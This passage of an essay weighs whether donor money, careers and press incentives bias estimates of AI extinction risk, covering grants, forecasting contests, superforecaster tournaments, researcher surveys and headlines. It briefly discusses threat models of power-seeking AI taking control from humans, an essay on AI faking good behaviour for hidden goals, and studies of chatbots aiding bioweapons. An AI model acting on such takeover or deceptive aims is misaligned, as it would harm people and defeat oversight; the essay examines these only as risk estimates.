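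The accusation may fit the next few years better than 2026. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public, according to Pollard. The pledge is voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But Coefficient Giving is popular with Anthropic executives and is openly preparing for a surge in donations. If much of that money goes to AI safety, current and former Anthropic staff will be directly funding research used to judge the company.

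### Fellowships, jobs and a single donor

Good Ventures pays for almost every step that takes a student into AI safety work. Among the recent grants that Kindora lists are:

- $1.6 million to Arcadia Impact for student groups on effective altruism and AI safety
- $9.3 million to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, including $2.7 million for marketing
- $2.1 million to Meridian Impact for research fellowships on risks from advanced AI
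- $4.6 million to MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers

The jobs at the end of this path are often at organisations that the same donors support.

Several stages of mild selection can add up to a strong effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 students put the risk from AI at 1% and the other 20 put it at 10%, for an average of 2.8%. If those who say 10% are twice as likely to continue at each of three stages (the student group, the fellowship and the first job), they are eight times as likely to remain at the end. They then outnumber the others two to one, and the average estimate among those who remain is 7%.

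People who stay might also change their figures. Berger told Smith that AI safety infrastructure of Redwood's kind clearly would not exist without philanthropy. A researcher there who came to think that the risk was 0.05% would, by the arithmetic above, have to conclude that the money for her salary should go to mosquito nets, which is an uncomfortable thing to conclude about one's own job. But she may well get a pay rise if she stops fearing AI and moves to an AI company, because skilled researchers can usually earn more there. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries so that they can compete.

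Organisations are more exposed than individuals. AI safety groups could lose their main donor, as nuclear policy groups lost the MacArthur Foundation. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspected that Moskovitz and other major donors held much of their wealth in AI. One commenter had asked an AI model for the probability of such a crash, got an answer of 10%, and thought the true figure might be higher. Another suggested that the loss might not matter so much, since a crash would probably mean that dangerous AI was further off. If so, grantees' funding would be most secure at the times they consider most dangerous.

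### The critical paper

The best-documented case of pressure concerns *Democratising Risk*, a paper criticising the field's dependence on a few rich donors. In an accompanying post, Cremer and Kemp described writing it as the most emotionally draining work they had done. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were expected to disagree. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, mostly for fear of offending funders such as Open Philanthropy.

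The two said they did not know whether the fears were justified. Several funders replied under the post. One offered to pay for in-depth criticism of effective altruism's ideas. Another said that whoever had warned the pair "didn’t speak for Open Philanthropy", and that discouraging such work would be harmful. Other readers thought the paper had met resistance because it covered too much without enough argument. One asked what "tried to prevent" meant and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw money.

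I think the episode is decent evidence that researchers feared the funder, but only weak evidence that the funder gave them reason to. Fear is enough to influence what people publish, as with the nuclear analysts who told Egeland and Pelopidas that they censored themselves. A funder can't remove that fear by announcing that it likes criticism, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down. But Cremer and Kemp criticised the field's methods and values more than its numbers, so we can't infer from their experience whether someone with a low estimate would have met the same reaction. Thorstad did publish such criticism on the funder's money, and the funder has also offered prizes for arguments that might change its mind.

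### What the funder pays for besides alarm

Coefficient Giving's spending does not simply follow the highest catastrophe estimates. In November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had raised their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026–2028, including $2 billion to expand malaria work. At $5,000 a life, the $4.5 billion would save 900,000 people, though probably fewer in practice, because the cheapest opportunities are funded first.

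A donor who believed the $125 figure in the worked example would never do this, because she could save forty times as many lives, in expectation, by giving the $4.5 billion to AI safety. The funder must either doubt that its AI grants are that effective, think the field can't absorb that much money, or prefer not to bet everything on one argument. Its staff have given versions of the second and third reasons, and say that staff time is the main limit on their AI and biosecurity grants. For any of these reasons, a grantee who raises her risk estimate from 5% to 20% can't expect four times the budget.

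The malaria money is evidence against the idea that the donors need AI to be dangerous. If they came to think it was harmless, they would have plenty of other causes to support, and staff who already know how to support them. The AI grantees wouldn't have those alternatives, and the malaria money doesn't show that they are unbiased.

The people with the most extreme estimates have also had trouble getting funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders think that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, was on one critic's list of groups that couldn't get money from Open Philanthropy. The critic ran another group on the list, so he was hardly neutral. He attributed the exclusions to the funder's concern for its reputation and Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, and didn't claim that anyone had been turned away for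 giving too high an estimate. Others complained that the funder had discouraged people from telling politicians bluntly how dangerous they thought AI was. Staff replied that outsiders usually guess wrongly about why an application failed, and that they had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with them on basic questions, including whether AI poses a global catastrophic risk.

If the complaints are even partly right, the funder favours applicants whose estimates are high enough to justify a grant but not so high that they embarrass the donor, which probably means between 1% and 20%. Money would then push the highest estimates down, contrary to the usual accusation that it pushes estimates ever higher, though it could still push low estimates up. Nobody has checked this by asking the funder's grantees and rejected applicants for their estimates before and after the decision.

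## Prizes and studies that could have lowered a funder's estimate

In 2022 and 2023, two of the largest funders who worry about AI offered prizes for arguments that would change their estimates, and one of them also paid superforecasters to review an alarming report by its own employee. A funder that wanted only frightening answers would have had little reason to do this. It is less clear whether the contests or the review changed the funders' minds.

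### The Future Fund's offer

The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes in September 2022 for work that changed its assumptions about AI. Those assumptions affected how it would spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published his own probabilities and how far an entrant had to move them. Most of the probabilities concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as cheap AI that can replace human workers in any job.

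| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

The terms for the catastrophe question favoured sceptics, who could win $1.5 million with a weaker argument than alarmists needed. One way to measure an argument's strength is by how much it should change the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Moving Beckstead from 15% to 3% would divide his odds by about 6, while moving him from 15% to 75% would multiply them by 17.

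But even at 3%, there would still have been a case for AI grants. In the earlier $10 million example, mosquito nets or vitamins become the better buy only when the risk falls to around 0.3%, and the fund offered nothing extra for an argument that would lower its estimate that far.

Beckstead conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. As a check, superforecasters chosen by the company Good Judgment would review some of the most popular entries. If they thought an entrant had deserved one of the largest prizes but the fund hadn't awarded it, the entrant would get at least $200,000. The fund kept the final decision on everything else. It didn't plan to read every entry and expected to find the good ones partly through people it trusted, which would have made it harder for an outsider to win.

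Still, the fund had put its estimate in writing before it saw the arguments, so anyone could have compared it with the fund's later estimate. Almost nothing else in this dispute allows such a comparison. But FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very likely never be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

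Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest with much less money. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 for six essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. They hoped, among other things, that people who had begun work for the Future Fund's prizes would publish it.

The contest drew 135 entries. The winners, listed by Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, were:

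| Prize | Author | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is less than 1% likely, by default, to fake good behaviour in pursuit of hidden goals |
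| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events give a starting estimate for an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that imitates people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Estimates of AI risk fall when uncertainty is handled differently |

A reader asked how much the winners had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft answered that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton", even among the staff who had judged them. He said the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical than the judges, who had been looking for the best challenges to their own position.

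Critics of the funder can take the remark as proof that the contest was for show, but it also fits judges who had already allowed for the usual objections and so wouldn't expect good versions of them to change their minds much. The announcement doesn't give any judge's estimate from before or after the contest. Open Philanthropy also had no official figure for outsiders to track, whereas they could have tracked Beckstead's 15%. It had considered using outside judges, but decided that they could not say whether an essay had changed the staff's thinking.

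Some of the strongest complaints came from people who were more worried about AI than the winners were. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had already published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets and was puzzled that it had won. Zach Stein-Perlman thought at least three of the winning essays were weak, and feared that readers would trust them because of Open Philanthropy's standing. If he was right, its prize money was drawing more attention to low estimates than they deserved.

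Bates's essay shows how much can depend on a technical choice. He combined survey answers with the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying n people's odds together and taking the nth root. For the five honest teams from the first section, who estimated a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%, the ordinary average is 2.9%, but the geometric method gives 1.1%. Stein-Perlman thought Bates should have used the ordinary average, which was 9.7% for Bates's data. Jaime Sevilla, who studies forecasting, defended the geometric method because it has done better on complex questions with known answers. He thought Bates's real mistake was to treat a person's answers about each stage of a catastrophe as independent.

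The prizes come to about $1,700 per entry. That may persuade a sceptic to write down an argument she already has, but it isn't enough to live on, whereas someone who thinks the danger is serious can apply for a salaried job working on it. The contest therefore did little to offset the tendency of full-time work on AI risk to attract worried people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

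In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. From June to October that year, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to change one another's minds. Most of the experts were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological risks or existential risk in general.

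Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy. The organisers instead paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Neither task directly rewarded high or low estimates. The table gives the median probabilities by 2100, with a catastrophe defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

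| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The nuclear estimates make it harder to attribute the experts' high AI figures to AI money. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war about seven times as high as superforecasters did, almost the same ratio as for AI, although the MacArthur Foundation had announced a year earlier that it was leaving the nuclear field. Perhaps people who specialise in a danger tend to rate it highly whether their field is gaining or losing money. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and biological risks, which suggests that general outlook matters too.

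The experts were not a random sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange scenarios seriously. Both differences suggest selection, which could explain part of the gap.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. This doesn't show that forecasters would refuse to adjust their own estimates for money, because the bonuses rewarded changing other people's. It may not show much about the arguments either. Participants recalled teams of a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week to arrive. One said their group had hardly argued at all.

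Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament. In December 2022, after the forecasts were in but before the institute published them, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later work. The prize followed in September 2023, when the superforecasters' low figures were already public. So the institute published an estimate well below what most of the funder's grantees would give, and lost nothing by it. But the $6.3 million can't have been a reward for the published result, and people worried about catastrophe could also quote the experts' higher figures.

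### Superforecasters and the Carlsmith report

Open Philanthropy paid for a more direct challenge, a review of a report by its employee Joseph Carlsmith. The 2021 report estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The Future Fund started the review, which used Good Judgment's superforecasters, and Open Philanthropy took over the cost when FTX collapsed.

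Carlsmith had split the catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The superforecasters did the same.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
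| Unsafe versions seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They expected powerful AI to arrive and to be hard to make safe, but they thought people would stop it before it took over. They also disagreed with Carlsmith about the last step, which is partly a question of values. If they had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for that step, the product of their estimates would have risen to 0.5%.

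The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that all six steps would happen when asked directly, five times the 0.2% implied by their answers on the individual steps. On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, which implies a 2.4% chance of both. This question covers another 130 years and defines the AI differently, so the answers don't have to match. Still, any of the three figures could be cited as "the superforecasters' estimate".

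The superforecasters' 6% is also below the 7% threshold at which the Future Fund had promised a half-million-dollar prize. Beckstead's question had the same condition, AGI by 2070, so the fund would have crossed that threshold if it had adopted the superforecasters' estimate.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so far ahead, and said he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He did acknowledge that if high figures would have made him more confident, low ones had to make him less so. His employer had paid for a review that put the risk at a fifth of his original estimate, and he published it with links to the individual reviews. This is good evidence against the funder having hidden unwelcome numbers. It is weaker evidence of openness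 to persuasion, because Carlsmith himself decided how much weight to give a review of his own report.

### Chatbots and biological weapons

In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn accused Open Philanthropy of paying for studies that could only be alarming. The post, *Propaganda or Science*, followed up the citations on biological weapons in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future AI models would be too dangerous to release in a form that anyone could download and modify.

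Much of the evidence traced back to one experiment in which students without scientific training used chatbots to look for dangerous information. The experiment had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show whether chatbots made anything easier. A later study by some of the same researchers also lacked such a group.

Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations involved. It had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the first experiment's researchers worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suggested that either the funder had sincerely wanted to know the answer and the researchers had left out the control group by mistake, or the funder "got what they paid for and what they wanted".

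One of the later study's researchers conceded that the study, which had no control group, did not show that existing open models greatly increased the risk. But the team's main concern was future models, and the policy paper had said that it wasn't calling existing ones too risky. Other commenters pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded work that found AI unimportant to biological risk, some of it at the Future of Humanity Institute. An employee of another grantee could recall only one case of the funder asking for a specific project. The criticism of the experiments is sound, but it doesn't show that the funder wanted them to be bad.

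The research organisation RAND ran the missing comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams of researchers play attackers and draft plans, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a chatbot. Experts then scored how workable the plans were. The chatbots, from summer 2023, made no statistically significant difference. Lizka (2024) reports in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* that none of the plans was judged workable.

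RAND's president had publicly argued for regulating powerful AI models, so a more alarming result would have suited him better. The researchers had also published their method in 2023, before the final results, which would have made a reassuring answer awkward to withhold. But RAND funded the study from its own income and gifts from unnamed donors, so it doesn't prove that a worried funder paid for a study that gave a reassuring result.

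The study was also small, with four teams without a chatbot and eight with one in the main comparison. With so few teams, a simple test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly two standard deviations, more than twice the largest gap between the two sides' experts in Murrie's experiment. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Walsh (2024) added in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND may have overstated its conclusion, because the teams only wrote plans.

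One reader of Lizka's summary was disappointed that the study was getting less attention than papers with worse control groups or none. If that was typical, the public would have heard mostly the alarming results, regardless of who funded them.

RAND published a less reassuring study a year later. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded that models could already guide a motivated user. By August 2026, another RAND report called the danger potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The models had improved enormously in between, which is a good reason for a conclusion to change. But the 2024 and 2025 studies used different methods, so comparing them can't show how much of the change came from the models.

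### Were the low estimates better?

The superforecasters' record on AI makes it hard to justify treating their figures as an unbiased baseline and attributing anything higher to money or community. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's first 38 questions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| What happened | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
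|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvements in AI drove all four outcomes, so the outcomes weren't independent. If they had been, they would together have been about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

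The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists seem to have expected more from the technologies they studied, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

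Newer forecasts show the same pattern for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

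Todd also scored his own forecasts for the institute's current panel on AI. He had been more optimistic than most of its members about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which uses funding from Good Ventures to encourage people to work on AI risk, so fast progress helps his case. But these outcomes are easy to check, and the institute reached the same conclusion about who was furthest off in its own scoring. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

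Forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without being equally wrong about extinction. In the Carlsmith review, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that people could build highly capable AI by 2070. Raising that to 100% would lift the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.26%. Most of their disagreement with Carlsmith was about whether people would keep control, which a mathematics score can't settle. Faster progress might still make control harder by leaving less time to notice and fix mistakes.

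Funders may soon be able to get estimates from AI forecasters. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI forecasters had probably matched skilled humans on its standard test. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems. An AI forecaster has no salary or friends to lose, but it is trained on what people have written, and the companies that train the underlying models have a large stake in the estimates.

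In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to less ordinary questions. His first example is the conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. The Future Fund's 15% was a conditional forecast about an event that might be decades away.

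## How the press reports the chance of human extinction

Most people see the results of a forecasting tournament only as one percentage in a headline, without the question that was asked or the range of answers. Many of the percentages for AI come from AI Impacts, a small research project that Katja Grace leads.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, asking when machines will reach various abilities and how good or bad the results will be. Its survey received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It published the 2024 results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 round the largest of its time, although the same page lists the larger 2023 round.

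The report on the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covers three versions of the question about extinction, which were assigned to respondents at random. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median was also 5% for a version limited to the next hundred years, but 10% for one limited to humans losing control of AI. The 10% median is inconsistent with the 5% median for the broadest version, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

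### One set of answers, several headlines

The median, the mean and the share above a threshold can differ widely when a few people give very high answers. Suppose 20 researchers respond. Three say 0%, three say 1%, two say 2%, three say 5% and four say 10%. The other five say 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. These invented answers roughly match the 2023 results, and a journalist could truthfully report any of the following.

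| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Mean | 16.1% |
| Share who say at least 10% | 45% |
| Share who say more than 10% | 25% |
| Share who say 1% or less | 30% |

The two highest estimates account for half of the mean. The median doesn't depend on how extreme they are, but it can jump when people answer in round numbers. If two of the researchers who said 5% switched to 10%, the median would double to 10%, while the mean would rise only to 16.6%.

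In January 2024 most headlines used the median estimate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes them as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed the 5% to more than 1,500 researchers, as though they had agreed on it. VentureBeat led with a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within 20 years. IFLScience's headline gave no number and said only that many researchers thought there was a chance of extinction.

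The press mostly reported the 5% figure, the lowest of the usual summaries, although the mean of 16%, or the finding that almost half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance, would have been more frightening. But it made the result more alarming by leaving out "disempowerment" and reporting the whole 5% as the chance of extinction. Grace concedes that this can mislead. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and she thinks the share of the probability that they meant for literal extinction may be low.

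Alexander reported that over half of the respondents in the 2024 results gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He used these figures to argue that researchers outside the big AI companies are worried too. The share giving at least a 10% chance was already between 41% and 51% in 2023, so it may have risen by about ten percentage points or hardly at all, depending on the wording behind the new figure. Comparing "over half" with the earlier median of 5% makes the change sound bigger.

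The estimate also depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a nearly identical question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and AI had improved in the two years since the researchers answered. A reporter who polled this audience would have had a much more dramatic story, even though nobody in the room had exaggerated.

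Readers who ask a chatbot about the risk see little of the disagreement among researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average answer of 10.2% across 241 models, with the middle 90% of models answering between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models don't depend on grants, but they were trained on human writing, including press coverage, so their agreement is not independent evidence that 10% is right.

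### From surveys to individuals

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and journalists turned to reporting what individual insiders believed. The next day, Axios published Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which discussed p(doom). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts. Nine worried experts are easy to find in a field of many thousands, so readers can't judge from such a list how common the worry is.

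The following month, Time published an essay by Geoffrey Irving, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The magazine summarised it with his statement that there is about a 50% chance "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving runs Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant, so he has money at stake, but that alone doesn't show that the money raised his figure.

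Irving's 50% estimate is ten times the median in the 2023 survey. A newspaper that quotes only him presents the evidence selectively, even if it quotes him accurately.

Press reports can also easily leave out the conditions attached to individual estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave about 50% in an interview without naming a time period. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose somebody accepts that 70%, sees a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and would put the risk at 10% in that case. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, so a headline that gave 70% without the condition would nearly double it.

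Surveys about policy can add to the confusion, because support for a slowdown isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may want a slowdown because 1% of humanity is 80 million people, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose one because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

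### Did AI Impacts' funders get what they wanted?

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and some AI researchers suspect that this influenced its survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

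Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the survey's choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation to take part, and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to respond than junior people or those eager to be heard.

Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She also said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction from AI. She gives a fuller defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, where she writes that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular donor. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, who get $50 each to make participation more representative, and that it would be odd to pay for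 that and then bias the sample on purpose.

This answers the charge of influence better than the charge of framing. Funding may be easy to find because donors who worry about extinction want somebody to ask about it. A donor more worried about algorithmic discrimination would have paid for different questions, and the headlines of January 2024 would have been about something else. But respondents get the same $50 whether they answer 0% or 90%, so the payment gives them no reason to prefer a high figure.

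Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023 responded. If 45% of the 2,778 respondents gave at least 10%, that is 1,250 people, or about 6% of everyone invited. The true share could be that low only if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, which is very unlikely. Still, applying the 45% figure to everyone invited depends heavily on the respondents being typical.

Grace gives several reasons to think the respondents were representative. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit because of the questions on extinction. Women and people who had studied in Asia responded less often than average. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but people who had studied in Asia gave higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment,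 so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

Her best evidence comes from survey respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. They are also the closest thing to a comparison group for testing whether money, careers and media attention raise estimates, since hardly any of them can have been living on AI safety grants or promoting a book about extinction. But they had barely considered the subject, so some may have been repeating a number they had read in the news.

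The survey of college graduates and lightning deaths raised the worry that people say 5% when they mean something tiny. Grace also addresses this, arguing that someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. That is a fair point about researchers who use probabilities at work. But a person with no real estimate might choose 5% because it sounds like "unlikely but possible", and the contradictory medians for different versions of the question suggest that many respondents had no settled figure.

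Sceptical articles can have overconfident headlines too. The Scientific American headline stated as fact that the survey "exaggerates" the risk, but the line underneath said only that the survey "may have been biased". None of the critics in the article showed that a more neutral survey would produce a lower number.

The attention doesn't seem to have pushed up the survey's results over time, at least until 2023. By Grace's account, the first survey became the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and Time later honoured her with a profile, *Katja Grace*. The median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, before this attention, and still 5% in 2023. The profile, however, overstated the agreement among AI researchers. It claimed that they "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but even in the 2024 round more than a quarter did not say it should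 have a higher priority.

### What a negative headline is worth

The best evidence that alarming headlines attract readers comes from Upworthy, a website known for shareable stories. Between 2013 and 2015, its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and recorded which ones people clicked. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Claire Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments, with about 105,000 versions of headlines and story packages, and used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. Because visitors saw the versions at random, a difference in clicks within an experiment can't be due to different readers or a different story.

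In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. The 2.3% is relative to a base rate of roughly 1.5% (5.7 million clicks in about 370 million views). If 100,000 people see a headline, one extra negative word brings about 1,575 clicks instead of 1,540. The extra 35 clicks hardly matter for one article, but a publisher with thousands of articles might notice them.

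Upworthy's editors changed the headline and left the story as it was, so the experiments show how a publisher can gain from presenting the same facts more grimly. They don't show that scientists raise their estimates to get into the news. Changing "5%" to "50%" in a headline adds no negative words, so the study didn't test whether a higher probability attracts more readers. Nor do the results for particular emotions favour doom, since words associated with fear slightly lowered the click rate, while words associated with sadness raised it.

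Clicks would raise a scientist's estimate only if editors noticed that high estimates attract readers and called the scientists who give them, and scientists then learned that saying 20% gets them on television and saying 2% doesn't. If editors favor high estimates but scientists don't respond, the press over-represents high estimates without any scientist changing theirs. A news site could test whether higher estimates attract more readers by randomly showing people a headline with either a 5% or a 20% estimate, both from real experts.

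### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gets worldwide coverage for its Doomsday Clock, which doesn't give a probability. Scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the magazine in 1945, and two years later it put the Clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose seven minutes because it looked good. A board of experts now sets the Clock, and the Bulletin announces the time each January. In January 2026 it was 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

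The minutes on the Doomsday Clock are not units of risk. The Bulletin set it at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, after the Cold War, and it now stands at 85 seconds, a twelfth of that, but the board has never claimed that a catastrophe is now twelve times as likely. Nobody can score the Clock against events either, as Booker and colleagues scored Lugar's survey. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which began and ended between settings, and its next move was away from midnight, to twelve minutes.

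The Bulletin depends on donations, and a new record makes a better news story than an unchanged clock. But it has moved the hands away from midnight eight times, and in January 2024 it left them at 90 seconds when it could have set another record. The Clock's defenders can say that it is a symbol for drawing attention to nuclear weapons and other dangers, much as Carl Sagan's article in Parade drew attention to nuclear winter. That is a reasonable purpose, but reporters who describe the Clock as a measurement imply a precision that its makers do not claim.

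### Paying for journalism about AI

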